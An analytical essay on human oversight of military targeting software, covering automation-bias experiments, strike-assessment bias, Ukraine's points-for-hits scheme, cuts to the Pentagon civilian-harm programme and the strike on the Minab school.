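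The civilians and cadets differed in more than military training. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, around three years before the cadets, and chatbots became part of everyday life in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because the task did not change. But they concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from the later date, and they can't say whether training caused the lower rate of automation bias.

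Perhaps the experiment's most important limit is that every participant had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which is a standard remedy for automation bias. An analyst using Maven sees the label first and may never form an independent opinion. The low rates found in the experiment may therefore not carry over to systems that don't require an answer first.

### Experiments with other military personnel

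A much larger and more realistic experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI decision-support system. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the difference.

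This is good evidence that military personnel don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they trust it too little, because it compares how they treat two sources of advice without taking into account whether the advice was right. Suppose 70 per cent of proposed strikes are justified, whoever proposes them, and participants approve 70 per cent of the software's proposals and 80 per cent of the human officers'. Participants would appear averse to the software, when in fact they trusted their colleagues too much.

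The result is hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets that the Israeli officer B. described. But the participants in the experiment had no superiors pressing them for more targets or permitting them to skip the usual checks. Kahn and colleagues argue that when commanders write procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders, not with a bias in the operator. An officer who privately distrusts Lavender could still approve each of its targets in 20 seconds under such procedures.

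Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations, and he worries more about a danger unrelated to misplaced trust. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. If software removes that limit, officers who judge every proposal correctly could still cause far more destruction than before. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no data for it.

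In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers, run in August and September 2024. Each officer watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching or passing friendly soldiers and clicked a mouse to choose whether to shoot. Some films included advice in the form of labels like those of an object detector, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly changed how often participants made the right choice.

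Participants could see the stranger, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong, so it is not surprising that many ignored the labels. With a sample of 81, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Even so, the labels might have been useful. In one series of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, participants chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, which means they shot someone who posed no threat in most of the camera films. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these errors.

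Opinion surveys cover more senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In his conjoint experiment, each officer judged invented systems whose features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature mattered. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when a human kept some control and when international bodies regulated it. Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy.

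These officers say they would be selective about which advice they trust, which contradicts the idea that soldiers defer to machines without thinking. But what people say they would trust poorly predicts what they do late at night with a queue of targets. An officer who sincerely values human control may still not open the image to check the system's label.

The tasks in these experiments also cover only a small part of a staff's work. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and the researcher knows which. Mary Frame and colleagues (2023) studied decision-support systems for planning intelligence-gathering routes, where one plan can be better than another but neither is simply right. The same is true of much of the work in a targeting cell, such as choosing a weapon or the hour of an attack. Over-reliance is harder to measure in these tasks because researchers must first agree on how good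 each plan was.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as harmful as following it. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own wrong judgement.

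According to the U.S. Navy's investigation, the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter. On that account, the crew expected an attack and misread or misreported information that the system had recorded correctly. The case shows that people under stress can fail to take in correct data, but it is not a pure example of algorithm aversion, because by that account nobody considered the system's assessment and decided to distrust it.

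In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings, so both human and machine failures contributed. The Patriot does more than advise, but these accidents raise the same question of trust as advisory software because the crews relied on an incorrect classification.

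A general instruction to trust the system more might have saved the airliner but would have done harm in the case of the two jets, where less trust might have saved them. A habit of checking the classification against separate information could have helped in both cases. The Vincennes crew could have checked the aircraft's altitude, which was rising. A Patriot crew would have needed another source, such as a controller who knew where friendly aircraft were flying, and enough time to ask.

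### When better software lets more mistakes through

People may check less carefully as software improves, and this can cancel out the improvement. Consider 1,000 proposals that officers review before approval:

| | Older software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of errors that officers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 8 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 12 |

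The better software makes fewer than half as many mistakes, yet two more of them get through. The general formula is:

errors that pass = proposals × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

With the better software, officers must catch at least half of the errors to do as well as before. If they still caught 60 per cent, only 8 of its 20 errors would get through, and the new software would be safer. Whether it is safer therefore depends on how much less vigilant officers become, which an army can't learn from the software's accuracy alone.

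There is some evidence that it does fall. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This supports the direction of the drop in the example, but its size, from 80 to 40 per cent, is an assumption.

Officers may not notice that they have become less careful, because they judge the software's reliability mainly by the errors they catch. With the older software, they catch 40 errors in 1,000 proposals and might conclude that it is wrong 4 per cent of the time, which is close to the true rate of 5 per cent. With the better software, they catch 8 and might conclude that it is wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 2 per cent. Each error they miss makes the software seem more reliable, which gives them less reason to check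 later proposals carefully.

A commander who measures only overall accuracy could miss the problem too. Suppose officers wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the older software's good proposals (95 of 950) and wrongly reject 2 per cent of the better software's (about 20 of 980). Wrong decisions of all kinds fall from 105 to about 32, even though wrong approvals rise from 10 to about 12. An army therefore has to report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

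### Training and explanations

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents with Tesla cars, airliners and air-defence systems, and recommend training, design and organisational processes to counter automation bias. The West Point results fit the case for training but can't prove it, because cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides training. The nine-country study suggests that a little training could backfire. If people with a slight knowledge of AI rely on it most, a brief introduction might make a sceptical officer overconfident in its advice.

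An army could cheaply test whether a training course helps officers tell right proposals from wrong ones. It would give the course to a random half of a staff, then show everyone the same mix of right and wrong proposals. The course worked if the trained officers rejected more of the wrong proposals than the untrained officers did, without rejecting more of the right ones. Asking officers afterwards whether they trust AI would not show whether the course had worked.

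Explanations seem to have worked in the Israeli experiment, since more detailed information closed the gap in approval between software and human sources. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional approvals are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same research, the most effective design measures encourage users to question an output and verify it independently.

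An explanation is more useful if it includes evidence the officer can test. The label "launcher, because of its length and shape" restates the software's conclusion, but a link to the original image lets the officer see that the long object is a crane. In an example from the Lieber Institute, software that detects threats from the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian. An explanation that the person's gait was unusual would be true, but it would make the false alarm more convincing.

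### Independent checks and planted errors

An independent check makes the officer form an opinion before seeing the software's. The analyst looks at the unmarked image and writes down "lorry" before the system shows its label, "launcher". If the labels differ, the officer and the analyst both know to look again. This addresses the weakness that the order of events in the West Point test concealed. It can also uncover errors of omission, because the analyst has to search the whole image and not just the areas the software boxes.

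This check takes up much of the time the software saved. People may also dislike the work and do it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the AI's known weaknesses. Grading is very different from targeting, and the workshops did not establish which method caught the most errors. Still, officers are unlikely to keep up a check that exhausts them throughout a long campaign.

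Checking only a sample saves time but catches few errors. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and officers independently check a random 100, they will see about two of the errors. Random checks are therefore mainly useful for measuring how often the software is wrong. To prevent harm, a staff would do better to focus its independent checks on proposals where a mistake would be worst, such as strikes in towns or on buildings whose database entry is old.

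Planting errors among the proposals could keep officers alert and show how many errors they catch. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If a staff with the better software added 30 false proposals to its 1,000, about 5 per cent of what officers saw would be wrong, as with the older software. If that brought their catch rate back to 80 per cent, 4 real errors would pass instead of 12. If officers caught 24 of the 30 planted errors, the commander could directly estimate their catch rate at 80 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points.

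No test of this method with targeting staff appears to be public, and using it during real operations would be dangerous. If an officer approved a planted proposal, the system would have to remove it before it became an order, and that safeguard could fail. Exercises avoid this danger, but officers who know they are in one may check more carefully than usual.

The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. Officers who learn to spot a tank in the middle of a lake may not notice a clinic that the database still lists as a barracks. A staff can also plant omissions, by hiding a correct detection or removing a known school from the practice copy of the no-strike list, and record whether anyone notices.

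## How reports after a strike change the system's picture of the war

After a bomb hits the farm, someone has to find out what it did. This battle damage assessment determines whether the launcher is removed from the map, stays on it or is listed for another attack. The assessment could also show the staff that the launcher was really a farmer's lorry, though the usual procedure is poor at revealing this.

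American doctrine divides the assessment into three stages. In the first, an analyst estimates the physical damage by comparing images from before and after the attack or by watching drone video. The second covers loss of function, which here means whether the launcher can still fire and, if not, how long repairs would take. The third covers the effect on the wider enemy system, in this case whether fewer rockets are landing on the port.

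The result at one stage doesn't determine the result at the next. A radar may look undamaged but not be transmitting, either because the bomb cut its power or because its crew switched it off to avoid another attack. Destroying one launcher may change nothing at the port if the enemy has 20 more. The last stage takes the longest, and by then the enemy may be firing less for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of rockets.

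| What the staff finds | What it can do next |
|---|---|
| The launcher is a wreck | Close the target |
| The launcher can still fire | Propose another strike |
| The "depot" in the target database is an ordinary farm | Correct the entry |
| Rockets still hit the port from elsewhere | Change priorities, for instance by looking for the ammunition supply |
| The object in the images was a lorry | Relabel the images and retrain the detector with them |

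Staff must know what the crew attacked before they can close a target. In an American air operations centre, the damage analysts did not use the planning software that showed last-minute changes to the tasking order, so they could have searched for damage at a building that no aircraft had attacked. Developers later added boxes for strike results to that software so that planners and damage analysts worked from the same record.

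### Why mistakes stay hidden

Damage analysts normally start from the target's recorded identity and assess how badly the weapon damaged the target. From above, a burnt-out lorry can look much like a burnt-out launcher, so they may report a launcher destroyed when the strike actually destroyed a lorry. A large second explosion would suggest that the vehicle carried rockets, but the absence of one proves little, because a launcher may have been empty.

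Mistakes about people are even harder to detect. Suppose a strike kills a man in the house of a militant the staff was looking for, and the staff records him as that militant because he was there. The file will then seem to confirm the score that put the militant on the list.

The unit that attacked often writes the first report, which is practical because it has the video and knows where the crew aimed. But its members may want to believe that the attack succeeded, and they have seldom seen the site from the ground. A second team that reviews the same video with the same label attached adds little independent evidence.

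Strike reports cover only the places that forces struck. They contain nothing about a launcher the detector missed or a good nomination that an officer rejected. An army that lowers its threshold for striking can examine the results of the extra strikes, but one that raises it gets no reports on the targets it dropped. An army therefore can't find the best threshold from strike reports alone, even if every report is accurate.

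### How 80 per cent becomes 95 per cent

Say an air force carries out 100 strikes and 20 of them hit the wrong target. Evidence of the mistake emerges for 5 of the 20, perhaps because a journalist reached the site or a family kept documents. The staff counts the other 95 strikes as correct. Its record shows 95 per cent accuracy, while the true figure is 80 per cent. The general formula is:

recorded accuracy = 1 − (share of strikes that are wrong × share of those mistakes that come to light)

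The recorded accuracy here is 1 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.95. An army can raise this figure by making fewer mistakes or by discovering fewer of them. If it dismissed its investigators and discovered only one of the 20 mistakes, its recorded accuracy would rise to 99 per cent even though its strikes had not improved.

The same bias can reverse a comparison between two places:

| | City with many local reporters | Remote district |
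|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes out of 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Share of mistakes that come to light | 50% | 10% |
| Mistakes on record | 10 | 3 |
| Recorded accuracy | 90% | 97% |

The software makes 50 percent more mistakes in the remote district, but a commander who compared the figures in the last row would conclude that it works better there. Recording 10,000 strikes instead of 100 would make those figures more precise but would not correct them.

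It would help if investigators picked 20 of the first 100 strikes at random, before anyone complained about them, and examined each as thoroughly as they would after a public accusation. On average they would find four wrong targets, matching the true rate of 20 per cent. A single sample of 20 could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but a larger sample would reduce that error. Getting access to the sites is a harder problem, because they are usually in enemy territory.

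### Correcting a record and retraining a model

Once the staff know that the farm is not a depot, they can correct its database entry. The correction affects only that site and applies the next time anyone looks up the entry. It can also include a date, a name and a reason, so a later officer can check or reverse it.

Retraining uses new labelled examples to adjust a detector's internal numbers, which can change its scores for every later image, including images of places that nobody has attacked. If a wrong label makes the detector worse, no single entry in the model contains the mistake, so developers have to find the bad example and train again.

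If the air force with 95 "correct" strikes used them all as training examples of launchers, 15 of them, or 16 per cent, would show something else. Fifteen scattered errors would hardly matter among millions of images, but a consistent error could matter a great deal, for instance if officers regularly mistook one type of farm lorry for a launcher. The retrained detector would then flag more of those lorries, and each one that forces destroyed would become another training example unless someone corrected the identification.

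Correcting records after strikes is an established practice, as the boxes in the American planning software show. In the documented cases of retraining, developers used people's labels on images. In the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, for example, analysts corrected Maven's labels so that developers could improve the models. No public account appears to show an army automatically retraining a model on the outcomes of its strikes, so the loop with the farm lorries is a risk and not an observed failure. Such a loop could arise in Ukraine, which verifies thousands of hits on video and also trains models on combat footage.

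### Ukraine's points for verified hits

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Ukrainian units can earn points for what they destroy and spend them on more drones. The government agency Brave1 devised the scheme, called the Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, and the agency's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, summed up its philosophy as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Under the scheme, drone pilots submit videos of their attacks to the government.

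In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, a reviewer identified as Volodia says his team analyses thousands of hits a day and separates targets that a drone hit from those it destroyed. Under the version of the points scheme launched in August 2025, units get points for hits confirmed in Delta, the army's shared map system, and use them to order equipment from an online shop, the Brave1 Market, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. The first brigade to use it received its drones six days after ordering.

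The scheme has become a major supply channel. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that more than 400 participating units ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias in less than a year. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* cites Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov's figure that about 95 per cent of drone units have joined. The ministry has also extended the points beyond drone strikes to reconnaissance, ground robots, snipers and some air defence.

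The government changes the number of points per target, and published figures differ widely. Janes gives 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (August 2025) put a tank at 8 points and a drone pilot at 25. Ten destroyed tanks would earn 400 points by the Janes figures and 80 by the Inquirer's, so a unit's total is a poor measure of its results unless the record also lists the targets.

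The tariff works like the target values in the weapon-assignment problem, except that the crews do the optimising themselves. At 8 points for a tank and 25 for a drone pilot, a one-in-three chance of killing a pilot is worth slightly more than the certain destruction of a tank. Commanders can change priorities across the whole front by adjusting the points, without rewriting each unit's orders. According to Volodia, capturing a Russian soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one.

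Fedorov has claimed that raising the reward for killing an infantryman had a large effect. According to Euromaidan Press, he told Politico that the government raised it from two points to six, and the number of enemies killed doubled in one month. The higher reward may have caused the increase, but crews may also have switched from vehicles to soldiers, filmed more of the attacks they were already making, or faced more Russian assaults that month. A comparison with units that kept the old reward could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

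The scheme rewards results that reviewers can see on video, so a crew that keeps Russian lorries off a road just by being overhead may have no hit to submit. Critics object that points and rankings turn killing into a game. The Inquirer likens the scheme to a first-person shooter, and the BBC asks in a headline whether it is "gamifying war". However, crews are fighting an invading army with or without the points, and headquarters must somehow divide a limited supply of drones.

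Supplying successful units first can also make the data misleading. A unit that faces heavy jamming or fog will record fewer hits, so it will earn fewer drones and then record fewer hits still, even if its sector needs drones most. Someone who looked only at the points might conclude that its crews were unskilled.

Video is much better evidence than a written claim. A small attack drone films its target from close range until impact, so a reviewer may see a uniform or a gun barrel that a satellite image would not show. Reviewers can also compare videos to stop two units from claiming the same tank. These checks probably work best near the front line, where few civilians remain, and less well in a town where fighters and residents dress alike.

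### Combat footage as training data

Ukraine has also opened its combat footage to companies and allies that want to train models. Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* that Fedorov announced a system for allies shortly after becoming defence minister. Ritters (2026) reported in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that the resulting portal opened in March 2026. It gives allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of drone footage, and the collection grows by over five terabytes a day.

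A related platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir's software and is open to Ukrainian developers with a security clearance, according to Digital State UA. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says the platform's datasets include normal and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. One main purpose is to help interceptors detect enemy drones, which carries less risk of mistaking a civilian for a target than picking out vehicles in a village. Another platform, Avengers Labs, gives Ukrainian and foreign companies access to frames from combat drone flights, according to Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data*.

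Fedorov has said that this data already trains the neural networks that automatically detect ground and air targets in Delta. His statement, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, is the clearest public evidence that an army at war retrains its detection models on combat data. He spoke of "millions of annotated frames", meaning images in which objects already have labels. Each label records what the annotator thinks the image shows, and someone may not have checked it at the site.

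Like Maven's detector in snow, such a model could perform worse in conditions unlike those in its training images, so a foreign army would have to test it again. Footage from the Ukrainian front may contain many camouflaged guns but few of the school buses and market stalls that a detector in a crowded city must not mistake for targets.

### Body counts and hamlet ratings in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam relied on similar measurements long before anyone could confirm a hit on video. Travis (1990) writes in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* that the war effort from 1965 to 1967 centred on attrition and pacification. Officials built reporting systems to measure both. Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so units reported how many bodies they had counted after a fight.

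Officers in Vietnam knew their superiors judged them by the body count. The retired general Douglas Kinnard later surveyed American generals who had served there, and most said units had often inflated the count. Guerrillas seldom wore uniforms, so a unit could also count a dead farmer as an enemy soldier. Video of each attack would have made it harder to invent deaths, but it would not have shown which of the dead were guerrillas.

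The body count also affected estimates of how many enemies remained. In 1967 the CIA and the military command argued over whether to include part-time village militia in the enemy's total strength. Suppose an enemy has 250,000 regular soldiers and 100,000 militia, and loses 50,000 people, half of them militia. A staff that leaves the militia out of the total but subtracts all the dead will report 200,000 remaining enemies. In fact, 225,000 regulars and 75,000 militia remain.

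American forces introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track pacification. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes it as a population database combined with monthly surveys, and notes that it was highly controversial even then. American advisers in each district graded hamlets on security and development from A (best) to E, with a separate V for those under Viet Cong control. Computers turned the grades into maps and trends.

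An adviser often had dozens of hamlets to grade and could not visit them all every month. The grades also reflected on the adviser's own work. Evaluators at the time asked whether advisers thought it more important to show progress or to report reality, and compared their ratings with those of hamlet residents, hamlet chiefs and analysts. These comparisons mattered because headquarters had little else to check the system against. South Vietnam had no reliable census, and the system was the only comprehensive record of population numbers and hamlet locations.

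A revised version in 1970 asked advisers more factual questions and left the grading to the computer, which made it harder to aim for a particular grade, but the answers were still limited by what the adviser knew. Ukraine's scheme has better evidence for each entry than either measure used in Vietnam. However, its units also benefit from the numbers they report, and counts of destroyed tanks are as poor a measure of the course of the war as body counts were.

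### How civilian harm gets into the record

Damage assessment focuses on the target, so armed forces need a separate process to learn about civilian casualties. A report of casualties may come from the attacking unit, a journalist, a relative of the victims or an outside monitor such as Airwars, a British organisation that collects local accounts. The command checks whether its forces struck near the reported place at the reported time, judges whether they probably harmed civilians, and may then open a full investigation. American law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to submit such reports.

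The first check can end the inquiry if the log of strikes is incomplete or the relative gives the wrong village. Some commands may not have been able to receive a report at all. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to U.S. Southern Command and learned that the command had no mechanism for receiving it, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

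Official counts of civilian deaths are usually much lower than those of outside monitors. In the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars put the minimum at more than 8,000. Airwars' figure may be too high where local sources count a fighter as a civilian or blame the wrong air force, and too low because it misses deaths that nobody reports. The coalition counted only deaths that its own staff accepted, and left out every case it couldn't confirm. The true number is uncertain, but for the official figure to be right, duplicates and misattributed strikes would have to account for most of Airwars' total.

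The difference is harder to measure for the war with Iran. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. His figure does not show that the other munitions harmed nobody, and he also said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, as The Intercept (2026) reported that month. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents by July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one investigation can cover many deaths and The Intercept does not separate the incidents by which country's forces attacked.

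Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in the 52-day American campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, about as many as it attributed to American attacks there in the previous 23 years.

### What became of the American civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had been building a system to collect this evidence and learn from it. After press investigations of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, it published an action plan in August 2022. According to Just Security, the plan put civilian-harm teams in the regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress also wrote the Center into law.

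The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined progress on the plan's 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly carried out seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly carried out the other four. A database for civilian-harm reports was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025. The programme's problems included slow hiring and vague instructions. Each office also reported its own progress through a tracking tool, and an official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports.

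On its first day in office, in January 2025, the new administration ordered plans for the Center's "disestablishment", according to Stars and Stripes (2025). In February the Army's secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief each proposed closing or sharply reducing it, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. By April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision, but the Army had stopped paying for the database. The programme's steering committee did not meet between December 2024 and September 2025.

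The Center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and two defence officials told The Intercept in July 2026 that the number had not changed. Central Command's civilian harm team went from ten people to one. The officials also said the Center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

The Inspector General concluded that the department may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy. Federal law requires the policy, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported the finding as a possible violation of the law. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation to write a compliance plan. The Joint Staff wanted the report to state that the department's components continue to meet their legal duties. Critics thought the report was too mild. The Center's former chief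 of harm assessments called it a "whitewash", and Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cited public reporting that around 90 per cent of the mission was gone.

Military officials told the Inspector General that the cuts also hurt the forces, because striking misidentified targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties to respond to the harm. The cuts also make such mistakes harder to find, so recorded accuracy could rise even if the strikes were no more accurate.

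While the Center lost most of its staff, it developed an AI assistant that helps units analyse the civilians and civilian sites around their operations. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time for such an assessment by 97 per cent, which would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. A current defence official said that a related tool, built with the help of the Maven Smart System, gave civilians better protection. That may be true, since a staff with only 18 minutes would otherwise have no assessment. But the time saved does not measure accuracy, and without the database, staff will find it much harder to compare the assistant's assessments with the harm that followed.

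## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader, and the American target database still listed it as part of the base.

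The Pentagon investigated the strike but has not published its report. Satellite images and the school's own website leave little doubt that the building was a school. Nearly everything known about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Several news organisations heard similar accounts, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. Officials in one agency also have a reason to blame another.

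### From naval base to school

Satellite images show the school building and the base inside one compound in 2013 and a fence between them in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the building was already walled off in mid-2015. Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), says the walls and separate entrances were completed in 2017. These dates are consistent if builders put up the main wall first and added to it later. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

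Anyone who searched for the site online could have learned that it was a school. It had a website with photos of its pupils, and a local business listing showed the alley outside with a sign reading "Girls School". Reuters also found that the school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC and gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", an IRGC missile unit. A hurried reader, however, might have taken the brigade's name as support for the old entry.

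It is less certain how the IRGC was using the rest of the compound. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Reuters could not confirm that the IRGC still used the base. Cooper may be right about the neighbouring buildings, but that would not explain why missiles hit the school, which had stood behind its own wall for about ten years.

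### The note that never reached the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs the main target database, known as MIDB. According to an earlier Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, MIDB dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. An automated successor is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

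In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in another digital tool, which was not linked to MIDB. Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. Bloomberg's sources say the analyst noted modifications to the site. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an American official says the analyst identified the building as a school. A note about a new wall would be a reason to investigate further, whereas identifying the building as a school should take it off the target list.

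Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite imagery that was seven years old and didn't show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and pitch that were visible in 2018. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the officials may not have recognised the changes it showed. If they didn't recognise them, a newer image alone might not have helped.

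The New York Times reported in March that the DIA had also paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles. The agency was therefore unlikely to recheck an entry for a naval building in a small town until the navy became a priority for the first day of a war.

### The weeks before the attack

Central Command had a standing list of possible targets in Iran, and staff added hundreds of locations to it in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Then negotiations with Iran collapsed, and the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets in a matter of days, according to Bloomberg's findings as reported by The New Indian Express.

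The DIA sent Central Command data on the school building with a code that marked it as a military target, and officers there produced the coordinates. Staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System along with many others, and Maven listed it among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

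The site was therefore already mislabeled when Maven ranked it. The ranking may still have mattered by moving the building from a long list of possible targets to a short list for immediate attack. No public account gives the building's score or establishes whether the building would have ranked lower on a list compiled by hand.

### The morning of 28 February

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at about 9.45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, a school day there. At around 10, school staff started calling parents to collect their children, a resident told Amnesty International (2026). State media announced at 10.15 that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, while the Iranian newspaper Etemad Online (2026) puts the first missile at 11.20. Many children were still waiting to be picked up.

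Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three missiles on the whole compound. However, Reuters saw signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, and Human Rights Watch (2026) identified at least eight impact sites. Reuters found no other strikes within five kilometres up to 2 March.

That pattern makes a stray missile very unlikely. Human Rights Watch concluded within a week that the weapons were accurate and guided and had not malfunctioned. The UN fact-finding mission later called the school "the intended point of impact", so a more accurate missile would not have prevented the deaths.

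The reported number of deaths varies by source. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's breakdown, while Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials. Airwars spent months matching names to open sources.

| Who counted | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician |
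| Airwars (Associated Press) | 157–168 | 157 people identified, including 123 children aged 13 or younger |
| UN and Iranian officials (Military Times) | at least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian Red Crescent (Reuters) | 175 | No breakdown |
| Iranian state media (The New Arab) | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |

Airwars' count is the easiest to check because it is based on the victims' names. The highest figure may come from a misunderstanding, since the Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total for all the dead, not only the children. Airwars also reports that between 95 and 111 people were injured.

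### The inquiries

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. But on 7 March President Trump said that Iran had done it, and two days later he said that he did not know enough about it. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to outdated data. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed the main finding to The Washington Post (2026).

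The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. Central Command has held it since. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) reported that commanders had never ordered the last stage of the battle damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the imagery and other intelligence. One source called this damage control, while an American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could read the interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

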